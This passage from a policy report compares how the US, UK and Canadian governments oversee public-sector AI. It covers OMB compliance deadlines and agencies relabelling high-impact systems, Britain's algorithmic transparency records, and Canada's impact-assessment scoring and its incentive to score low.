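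All 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act published a plan, 19 of them on time and the rest within weeks. The two groups of agencies aren't quite comparable, but the improvement among large departments is too big for that difference to explain. OMB had given them a template, it was clear what each agency had to produce, and the president who wanted the plans was still in office. Coverage was weaker among smaller agencies, and officers were publicly named at only 80 of the 266 agencies.

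The plans fell due again a year later, on 30 September 2025. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), an article by the government technology news outlet FedScoop, found no plan from 11 of the 24 agencies, although two of the 11 had published a separate AI strategy. The longest US government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and NASA and the Justice Department both mentioned it. The shutdown can explain further delay, but not why an agency missed the deadline in the first place. The template and the staff's experience should have made the second round easier, so the drop in published plans again suggests that they were a low priority.

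How much the officers could do is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 named officers already had another senior job, most often running the agency's IT. Officers at small agencies said this made sense because the AI work was not enough for a full-time job. Officers at large agencies said that answering questions from Congress, auditors and the press was already straining people with two jobs. Only the Justice Department had brought in somebody from outside government, a professor of computer science. One interviewee thought the council knew too little about AI.

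Money was also scarce. About a third of agencies asked Congress for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. Defense requested $435 million, while the others requested an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officers, enough for one or two people. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". The plans were also weakest on implementation. Of 42 agencies with plans, 37 described a governance board, but only 14 explained how the board would do what they expected of it. Twenty-five had written guidance on generative AI, and nine gave details of how their safeguards for it worked.

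### The inventory before the deadline

Agencies published their 2025 AI inventories from January 2026, about two months before they had to comply or stop using a system. Brookings, a Washington research institute, analyses the combined list in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The list has more than 3,600 uses of AI from 41 agencies, up 69% in a year, and agencies classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. The entries for over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

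That last figure shows how much work remained ten months into a twelve-month period, on safeguards that largely dated from March 2024. Agencies still had weeks to finish, and an empty box does not prove that nobody had tested the system.

The total is also a poor guide to growth. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA attributed this to a change in what it reported, not in what it did. The extra entries also lower the share of risky systems. The riskier categories, called "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" in 2024, made up 16.5% of the inventory that year. The share fell to 12.3% in 2025, but would have been about 14% without NASA's additional entries.

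Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses by name across the two years. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including software that sorts incoming threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said it had dropped the label because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

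### 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and compared their answers with the inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it told FedScoop or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 high-impact systems in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
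| Labor | One high-impact system, with all safeguards; had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards; its inventory showed unfinished monitoring rules and no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; two other high-impact systems had some safeguards but no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one high-impact system in operation did not yet meet every requirement |
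| Energy | Relabelled both of its high-impact systems in operation as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; had ended no system |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Reported no high-impact systems |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No reply and no updated inventory |

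*Agencies' positions shortly after the deadline.*

Veterans Affairs is the strongest evidence that the rule worked. The department accounts for most of the government's high-impact systems, so when it filled in its fields it probably closed much of the gap that Brookings had measured. It also stopped using four of the 94 systems it had been running, or about 4%. It is unclear whether the 810 new entries describe real tests. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, had told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory gave less detail on protecting veterans than its 2024 one.

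Compliance was weaker at NASA and the State Department. Each had told reporters something reassuring or neutral, while its own inventory listed safeguards as missing. Under a strict reading, the memorandum required both agencies to stop using the systems that lacked safeguards, if those systems were in operation. Neither reported doing so.

The Energy Department probably made a mistake when it first labelled two systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as high-impact, and the deadline gave somebody a reason to correct it by relabelling them. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an assistant for writing documents and email, and it is hard to see what decision about anyone's rights it would be the principal basis for. The Environmental Protection Agency may also have mislabelled its records system at first. Relabelling a system just as a duty falls due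 deserves suspicion, but whether it is evasion depends on whether the stated reason holds for that system.

Hardly any agencies used waivers. By autumn 2025 FedScoop had read about 20 compliance plans, most of which described a waiver process, but no agency said that it had approved a waiver. After the deadline FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had waived the independent review for a document search tool. The Energy Department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Agencies much more often decided that a use was not high-impact, which removes the need for the safeguard, whereas a waiver must be defended every year. The 2025 inventory has 110 uses that agencies had decided were not high-impact even though they fell into categories presumed to be.

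### Homeland Security after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one of the five silent departments, runs some of the most intrusive AI in the civilian government. At the end of January 2026, its inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The most contested was Mobile Fortify, an app that agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since May 2025 to photograph people in the street and match their faces against government records. The inventory showed that ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring rules, and had no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal.

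If that was still the position on 3 April, ICE should have stopped using the app. DHS published nothing that would settle the question. A partial shutdown had restricted DHS's work for more than 50 days, which partly excuses the late web page, but agents could still use the app under the same restrictions.

DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. DHS had mostly filled in the safeguard fields. Other changes ran in several directions:

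- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.
- DHS also downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition, but explained that officers used it as a search tool and that its output was not a principal basis for any decision.
- ICE moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status, and removed its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
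- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact. The tool had gone live in June, and DHS marked the appeal process as not applicable.
- ICE retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants from one to five on the likelihood that they would abscond, and had been running since 2019. The other had scored job applicants' CVs since January.

The two retirements may be the rule's most important effect in DHS, or they may be a coincidence. FedScoop reports no reason for either, and the CV tool had drawn separate attention after a press report that an AI screening error had sent untrained recruits to ICE offices. The licence plate reader is a clearer case, because a pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, and relabelling a tool that had been in operation for months does not make it a pilot.

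*GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the updated entry for Mobile Fortify describes the monitoring rules as sufficient but gives no results. It also reports that ICE neither tests nor evaluates the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. The entry is complete, but it does not show how often the app names the wrong person. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

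In September 2026 a new internal directive took effect at DHS. It keeps bans on improper large-scale surveillance and on using AI improperly to predict people's emotions or future behaviour. But Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found that it also lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper the officer cannot use it to avoid OMB's minimum practices. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the privacy and civil rights offices would have no independent review and that waivers would not expire. OMB's own waivers need renewal every year, a condition that a department would have copied if it had written its local rules to match OMB's.

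### When is AI the "principal basis" for a decision?

M-24-10 covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 memorandum covers AI whose output is a principal basis for one. Its 15 presumed categories do little to widen this, because they too include only AI that is a principal basis for a decision in those fields. If an official concludes that a tool merely supports a decision, the tool therefore falls outside both the definition and the presumption.

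DHS has relied heavily on the argument that a tool plays a supporting role, giving that reason for most of its 46 exempted uses. Its January figures also list 51 high-impact uses, so it exempted nearly half of the combined total. A rough comparison with the government-wide figures puts the share in the rest of the government at about 14%.

One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from documents such as arrest records and warrants. DHS's reason was that it outputs only address data. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) describes agents using ELITE to map possible deportation targets in an area, and calls it a fallacy to treat a tool as low-risk because a human reviews its output. Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group critical of the administration.

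The dispute is over the meaning of "basis". If it means the legal reason for an action, DHS is right, because nobody is deportable for having an address. If it means whatever in fact determined what happened, there is a good case that the tool's output is a basis, because the address determines which door the officers knock on, and a misread flat number sends them to the wrong family. The memorandum does not specify which meaning applies. It rules out the simplest defence, that a person looks at the output, since AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result.

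It is harder to justify exempting software that ranks cases. When a program sorts threats at an FBI field office, a person reads the top ones and decides what to do. If staff never reach the bottom of the list, nobody decides about the threats there, and the program's ranking is the only reason they are left alone. Vought lists this danger among the risks of AI, in a passage on systems that silently take no action. The definition of high-impact AI still leaves room for an agency to class such a program as mere support.

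There is still a good case for a narrow test. When OMB drafted M-24-10, commenters complained that its definitions caught innocuous uses, and OMB removed some of the presumed uses and adjusted the wording. Friedler would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision process, which she considers much easier to determine. She is probably right, but the answer would be yes even for the search box an officer uses to find a file and the assistant that drafts the letter afterwards. Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of 90 systems. Doing the same for all 3,600 uses would take more than 32,000 entries, and officials would copy most of them. A broad rule can lead to symbolic compliance just as a vague one can, and it takes testers away from the few systems that could do serious damage.

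In the inventory, agencies kept the risky label on 175 of the 207 matched uses that had carried one, so the narrower wording has not emptied the category. But the comparison covers only tools that appeared in both years under the same name. It misses any new tool that an agency entered as not high-impact from the start, which was probably the easiest time to make that choice because the agency had no earlier label to justify removing.

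Agencies could settle some of these arguments by experiment. The benefits department might hide the fraud score from investigators in a random sample of flagged claims. If investigators stopped payments in 60% of claims when they could see the score and in 20% when they could not, the score would be driving the outcome, however the procedure manual described it. If the figures were 22% and 20%, the department could reasonably say that the score only helped. Neither memorandum requires such a comparison, although the testing they do require would supply much of the data. Without one, the official who decides whether a tool is a principal basis has to estimate how much colleagues rely on it, and may have wanted the agency to buy it.

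### The people and contracts that the safeguards need

To follow the minimum practices, an agency needs someone to test the model, someone else to review the assessment and enough staff to hear appeals. Expecting agencies to have these people was optimistic in 2024 and became more so after the staff cuts of early 2025. The Biden administration had planned to bring in about 250 AI specialists by summer 2024 and 500 more in the following year. Many of the specialists it hired were still on probation when the cuts came, which made them easier to dismiss, and Brookings could not establish how many had left. Between the start of 2025 and the Brookings report of April 2026, the federal government advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

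A staff shortage affects some safeguards more than others. One analyst can write a monitoring plan, but independent review requires a second person who understands the system and did not help build it. NASA had not completed its independent review and Los Alamos had waived its own, though two cases are too few to prove a pattern. Staff shortages also threaten human review of decisions. Brookings notes that the administration had openly linked AI to workforce cuts. When an agency introduces a system so that it can manage with fewer people, the staff who might have checked its output have left.

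The remaining officials have many other requirements to meet. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, drawn from laws, executive orders and guidance, and ten bodies that oversee or advise on them. The requirements include research priorities and an AI training programme. The list does not rank the duty to stop using an unsafe system above the duty to publish a strategy.

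Some of the instructions also lack detail where officials most need help. An impact assessment has to cover the effects on privacy, but GAO found in March 2026 that OMB's guidance does not specify which privacy risks agencies should consider. A panel of 12 experts had given GAO examples, such as AI that combines harmless records into a revealing profile or identifies people in data with the names removed. The panel raised ten challenges that OMB could reasonably have addressed, and OMB's guidance fully addressed two of them. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by issuing new guidance or having agencies share their knowledge, perhaps through the council of chief AI officers. OMB sent GAO no comments.

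Contractors helped develop 72% of the operational systems whose inventory entries identify who developed them. An agency that doesn't own a model can test it only as far as the contract allows, so it needs to secure safeguards before signing. The 2025 memorandum's advice on this is mostly voluntary. Agencies "should consider" terms on monitoring and performance, and are encouraged to test what they buy where practicable. The government can evidently attach binding conditions to its AI purchases when it wants to. OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires agencies to have processes that ensure AI contracts comply with privacy law. Another order, from July 2025, requires contracts for large language models to meet the administration's "unbiased AI principles", which concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

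Agencies are not yet learning much from each other's contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. OMB had told agencies to use an online library to share what they learned, but officials at all four said they were not ready to do so because their own policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons. All four agreed to GAO's recommendation that they change those policies. An agency negotiating for the right to test a supplier's model may well be asking for a term that another agency has already obtained.

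## United Kingdom: public records of algorithmic tools

The British government requires central departments to publish descriptions of certain algorithmic tools on a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Departments can keep using a tool whatever its description reveals. This is much less demanding than the US rule of 2024, which required agencies to fix their riskiest AI systems or stop using them. The ATRS was voluntary when the government introduced it in November 2021, and in February 2024 the government announced that departments would have to use it.

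### What a record contains

Each record has two tiers. The first gives the tool's name, a contact address and a couple of sentences for readers with only a basic idea of what an algorithm is. The second is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It gives the post of the senior official accountable for the tool, the role of any supplier, how the tool works, what data it uses, and what risks the team has identified and tried to reduce. A new version of the form in May 2025 separated the data used to build a model from the data it handles in daily use, and made the form easier to complete for ready-made models.

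The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write once the team has the information. At five hours each, the 125 records published by April 2026 would have taken about 625 hours, or four months' work for one person, so the long delays must have come from other stages. The person in charge of a record has to get facts from the staff who use the tool, the data scientists and often a supplier. The lawyers, the data ethics team, the press office and senior managers may all have to clear the text before it goes to the central team. Few of them have much reason to refuse, but none benefits from hurrying. The guidance also tells departments to expect media attention, which probably discourages directors who are nervous about publishing.

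### Which bodies and tools are in scope

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which cover all government departments and those arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that serve the public or regularly deal with it. The first phase covered 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. Local councils and police forces may publish records but don't have to. The rules don't apply to bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies.

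A tool is in scope if it deals directly with the public, or if it has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process that affects them, which means that it meaningfully assists the process, for example by scoring or sorting cases. This is much wider than the US test, which covers AI only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The benefits department's fraud model would need a record even if its managers said that investigators made every decision. So would a program that converts handwritten application forms into text, because it might misread some people's handwriting more often than others'. The same program would be out of scope if archivists used it on old documents. Models that forecast demand for a service are also out of scope, as are assistants that civil servants use to summarise meetings. Pilots are in scope, and a department that retires a tool should update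 its record.

Officials decide what to leave out by imagining that somebody has asked for the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish whatever they would release, and remove or describe more vaguely any parts they would black out. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. Under the policy, this last case should be rare, and officials should not cite commercial secrecy too freely, since suppliers that sell to the state should expect some openness.

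For the fraud model, the department could describe how the score fits into an investigation and leave out the details that would help a fraudster avoid a high score. But the department makes this judgement itself. Someone refused information under the Act can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. The policy provides no equivalent way to complain about a missing record, although anyone who already suspects that a tool exists can ask about it under the Act.

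The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the standard. It took over in early 2025, when it absorbed the two teams that had shared the work. Each department in scope names a single point of contact, who finds the department's tools and arranges for someone to write the records.

### From seven records to 125

The standard had been open to volunteers for more than two years when the government announced the requirement on 6 February 2024, but hardly anyone had volunteered. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports seven records in March 2024. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which implies only six a year earlier.

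| Date | Published records | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Requirement announced in February |
| January 2025 | 33 | Scope policy published in December |
| May 2025 | 59 | New version of the form |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | Support sessions for public bodies began |
| April 2026 | 125 | Deadline for departments passed in December |

*Records in the public repository.*

The announcement changed little at first. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *How is AI being used in UK government?*, counts two further records in 2024 before the *Guardian* asked about the shortage that November. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. Departments had some excuse, because the government did not publish the policy setting out which bodies and tools the duty covered until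 17 December. For ten months its scope had been unclear to them, much as some US agencies did not know whether they had to produce a plan.

The government released a batch of records on the same day as the policy, and there were 33 by the end of January 2025. Ten of these came from local authorities, which were not required to publish. Those ten appeared two days before a parliamentary committee questioned officials about the standard. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, told the committee to expect about 20 more in February. The total reached 55 by early April, according to Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), so the extra records seem to have arrived a little late.

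Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the rollout at GDS, describes the work behind these numbers in Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. The announcement had ministers' support, but "just because something is agreed in a meeting" did not mean that teams would send in their records. Her team worked through the departments in phases and mapped the tools in each one with the departments' chief data officers.

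Central staff also helped teams complete their entries. From March 2024 they offered to guide groups of teams through the form over about nine weeks, with workshops and comments on drafts (Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024). In July 2025 GDS began a campaign of support sessions for individual public bodies.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The requirement and the workshops were in place by spring 2024, but few new records appeared until the following winter, when the press criticism, the scope policy and the committee hearing all came within three months. That suggests political embarrassment had a large effect. But departments must have spent months preparing some of the records published in December, so the earlier help probably contributed too.

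### A target that departments could meet

In June 2025, the government committed in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) to publishing records by the end of the year for all in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March 2025. The Government Digital Service reports that it met this target.

The target was easier to meet than it sounds. It depended on lists that the departments had drawn up themselves, so a tool that a department overlooked in March, or bought in April, could not count as a failure. It also left out arm's-length bodies. The policy's examples of these include the land registry and the prison and probation service, which makes decisions that matter a great deal to the people concerned.

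GDS's claim that the exercise gave it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms seems too strong. Two months after the deadline, the minister Ian Murray was asked how many AI tools central government was using and replied that no single mandatory reporting system counted them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Many of those tools would not need a record, but without a count nobody outside government can tell how many records ought to exist.

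*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on a website run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also counts compulsory and voluntary records together in its total of 125. By June 2026 the official repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations. At least 15 were councils and other local bodies, police forces or Welsh public bodies, none of which had to publish records.

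Of the 17 organisations in the first phase, 16 appeared on the list. The exception, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, may have no tools in scope. Unlike the US statute of 2020, the scope policy does not require departments without such tools to publish a statement confirming this. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a department missing from the list has no tools in scope or has not declared them.

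### What the auditor and Parliament found

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed public bodies about the standard in autumn 2023, before it became compulsory. Of the 87 that responded, 32 had AI in operation, with 74 uses between them (National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024)). Eight of the 32 said they always or usually complied with the standard, and 12 said they never did.

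Even eight may be too high, because the whole public repository held about seven records a few months later. A body could fairly have called itself compliant if all its AI fell outside the standard's scope, but the gap between claimed compliance and published records is a good reason not to rely on departments' own accounts.

The National Audit Office also found that 15 of the 32 bodies kept no register of the AI they were using, perhaps, it suggested, because most had only one or two uses each. The lack of registers helps to explain why GDS had to begin by mapping tools. Only 26 of the 87 bodies had a process for managing risk that explicitly covered AI, and 40 more planned to create one. Almost half complained of a lack of guidance, and some told the auditors that the existing guidance was hard to navigate and that they didn't know where to go for a definitive view.

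The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, took up the subject in January 2025. At the hearing, recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Luke Charters asked why there were only 33 records when the government had hundreds of AI contracts, and Munby agreed that there should be more. Charters then asked about "white mail", which had no record. The Department for Work and Pensions was using this system on letters from benefit claimants, which can contain sensitive details about their health. Munby replied that a record was coming, and that the department's senior civil servant was the right person to ask about the use of claimants' data. DSIT was responsible for the standard, but not for another department's tool.

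The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It also found problems that a better transparency form would not solve. Of the 72 old computer systems that the government considered highest-risk, 21 had no funding for repairs. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. The government had no system for collecting lessons from AI pilots across departments.

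The MPs were "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of government, and suggested placing a senior GDS officer inside each department. The government accepted the recommendation and set a June 2026 deadline for acting on it, but promised only to explore ways of bringing digital expertise into departments' leadership. A department could do that with its own staff instead of a GDS officer.

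### What happens to a department that does not publish

A department that ignores the requirement faces no automatic consequences. The requirement is a government policy and not a law, as Murray told Parliament in February 2026, so there is no fine or legal penalty. The department can keep using the tool.

The government relies instead on its control of spending. Departments need central approval for large digital projects, and a team seeking money for a tool in scope must first commit to publishing a record. Munby told the committee that tighter spending checks on high-risk AI were "the stick". In the United States, OMB declined to commit to a similar condition.

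The British condition has several gaps. It applies when a team requests money, so it misses tools already running on approved funds. It covers only spending above a threshold, and a department can now start using a capable AI tool for very little money. The checks that HM Treasury describes apply to spending flagged as AI, but the standard also covers older statistical formulas that nobody may think to flag. The team also only has to promise a record. Neither Murray nor HM Treasury mentions taking money back if the record never appears, although a department that breaks its promise may find it harder to get its next request approved.

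Beyond that, the main consequence of not publishing is embarrassment, and only if somebody notices. Charters could ask about white mail because the press had already covered it. The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* reports that many high-risk systems identified by British campaign groups were still missing from the register in 2025. It does not list them, and some may be legitimately exempt. But a register would be most useful for high-risk tools, and the departments that run them have the most to lose by publishing.

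### Do the records make people trust the government more?

The government expected the records to raise public understanding and trust. Before the launch, the research firm BritainThinks asked members of the public what they wanted from such a scheme. Its report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, concludes that publishing this information might slightly increase understanding and trust, but that few people were interested in the subject. Participants wanted all the information to be available somewhere, and expected journalists and researchers to read it for them.

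GDS says that in March 2026 it finished analysing the published records to find out how well they increase understanding and public trust. It says the work provided insights for future policy, but its announcement contains no findings, so it does not show that the records have increased either one. The method also seems unlikely to settle the question of trust. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but measuring their effect on trust requires showing them to people and comparing their answers with those of people who haven't seen them.

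Trust is also an awkward measure of success. An honest record of a badly designed fraud model should make people trust the benefits department less. If a survey found that the record had increased trust, there would be reason to worry about how the department had written it.

### Publishing a record and making a tool safer

The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a tool and doesn't require departments to test it. Suppose the benefits department publishes a full and honest record of its fraud model, which states that investigators confirm only three flags in ten. The department has complied with the standard, but claimants can still lose their payments because of the other seven flags. GDS staff check how well a draft record describes a tool, so a record can pass even if the tool works badly.

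A count of records also gives every tool the same weight. GDS's examples from 2025 include the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts and a council's system for finding tenants who are behind on their rent. The supercomputer's record was presumably quite easy to publish and reveals little that could embarrass anyone.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to replace testing, and that writing a record is useful in itself. Think Digital Partners argues that a department has to state exactly what a tool does, and in what context, to fill in the form. The official guidance adds that this helps the senior people responsible for a tool to understand it, and may reveal problems early. That is plausible, because the benefits department has to find the fraud model and name somebody accountable for it to complete the form. Those are two of the steps needed to turn a principle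 into practice, but the department would still need the rule, the test and the off switch.

They can also point out that a record takes little work to produce, so the requirement can cover far more tools than a heavy set of safeguards could. Some readers do use this kind of information. FedScoop could spot the relabelled licence plate reader at Homeland Security only because the department had published both versions of its inventory. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that openness could have reduced the harm from some past scandals, such as the algorithm that estimated British pupils' exam grades in 2020 and favoured private schools. This depends on experts reading the record in time and on ministers listening to them. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data values the records because campaigners can use them to explain to the public where government uses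 algorithms, but he thinks they are not enough to earn trust.

There is little evidence on whether departments behave differently once they have to publish. GDS has published the number of records but not how many changes they prompted. It could find out with little effort by asking each team, when it submits a record, what it changed while preparing it. The phased rollout also offers a rough comparison, because departments had to publish before most arm's-length bodies did. If departments had corrected or retired more of their tools in 2025 than arm's-length bodies with similar tools, that would be some evidence that disclosure changes conduct. The comparison would need care because the two groups do different work, and somebody would first have to list the tools that the arm's-length bodies were using.

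## Canada: an impact score that sets each department's duties

Canada also requires its federal departments to publish a form about certain automated tools, under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Unlike the British record, the form produces a score, which determines the safeguards a department must have before it uses the tool. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees spending and administration, brought the directive into effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The committee's staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain the directive and have reviewed it four times, most recently for the June 2025 amendments.

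The directive applies whenever a department uses software, AI or not, to make an administrative decision or to help an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a ruling on a benefit claim or a permit. Under the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes tools that only give the official a score, a summary or matched information from several sources. The benefits department's fraud model would be in scope, and ELITE, the address-finding tool that US Homeland Security exempted from the American safeguards, probably would be too.

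### From 65 answers to a level

The form is an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Sixty-five questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and the total, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
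- Level IV (very high): 76% and above

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points in total, ask what the department has done to reduce the risk. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. Below 80%, it gets no reduction.

Suppose the immigration department wants a model that sorts visitor visa applications into simple cases, which officers can decide quickly, and complex ones, which need a full review. The guide lists this kind of sorting as in scope. The scores below are invented, but the maximum scores are real.

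| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Visa tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, who is affected) | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System (what it does, who built it) | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm (whether anyone can explain its output) | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision (the kind of decision it supports) | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact (on rights, health, income and so on) | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data (personal information, quality, source) | 16 | 55 | 38 |
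| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

*Risk scores for an imaginary visa-sorting tool.*

A risk score of 98 is 58% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points (79%), the tool stays at that level. With one more point, the mitigation score passes 80%, the risk score falls to 49%, and the tool drops to Level II.

The level then sets the duties. The table gives the main ones from the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

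| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Also given to anyone refused | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
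| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

*Duties by impact level, 2023 version.*

At Level III, the visa tool would need approval from the deputy head, the civil servant who runs the department, and an officer would have to make every final decision. At Level II neither rule applies, so the directive would not prevent the tool from refusing a visa by itself. One mitigation point, perhaps for consulting one more group, can be the difference between the two levels.

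The draft amendments of November 2024, set out in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed stricter requirements for the lowest impact levels. Level I tools would need a public notice and basic staff training. At Levels I and II, a senior official would have to approve the tool, and staff would have to be able to override it. The draft kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

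### A named official with a list of tasks

The directive makes one person responsible for all of this, normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, one rank below the deputy head. The questionnaire has a field for that person's name. An advantage of this choice is that the official responsible for the visa tool already manages the officers who would use it, whereas a US chief AI officer often has another full-time job and no control over the programmes that use AI.

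For a Level II visa tool, that official has a fairly concrete set of tasks. The team fills in the questionnaire when design begins and consults the department's lawyers and privacy office. It sets up tests for bias in the data and the model, finds an outside expert to review the system, and publishes the review or a summary. Before launch, the team completes the questionnaire again to check that its answers still match what it built, and publishes the result in English and French. After launch, the department explains refusals to applicants and tells them how to challenge the decision. It also monitors the results and reports on how well the tool works.

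An outsider can therefore identify some breaches, such as a tool that is running without an assessment on the government's open data portal. This makes the directive more precise than the American principles of 2020, but mostly about procedure. For example, it requires departments to test for bias but doesn't specify how much bias is too much. The 2023 version also doesn't require a department to stop using a tool that does badly in its tests. At every level above the first, it does require a plan for keeping the service running if the tool becomes unavailable, which makes the tool much easier to switch off. The 2024 draft removed this duty because the government's security policy already covered it.

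### The incentive to score low

The team that answers the questions usually wants to launch the tool, and a higher impact level means more work and more people who can block it. A Level IV tool needs approval from a committee of ministers, which few officials would want to request.

One of the scoring rules adds to the problem: a team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on the risk questions it means that missing information can lower the score. Suppose the supplier of the visa tool refuses to explain how its model works, so the team cannot answer questions that would have added 14 points. The score falls from 98 to 84, just under 50%, and the tool drops to Level II without any mitigation credit, even though the supplier's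 secrecy ought to raise the level.

Adding the points together also treats different risks as interchangeable. The impact and decision areas, which deal with what happens to people, carry 60 points, or 36% of the total. A tool with the worst possible answers in both areas and no points elsewhere would be at Level II. This case is extreme, because a tool that can seriously harm someone will usually also use personal data and score points for it. But a tool with no data risk cannot reach Level IV, because the other five areas add up to only 67% of the total. A rule that the worst answers on impact always mean at least Level III would prevent the Level II result, but it would make the scoring somewhat less simple.

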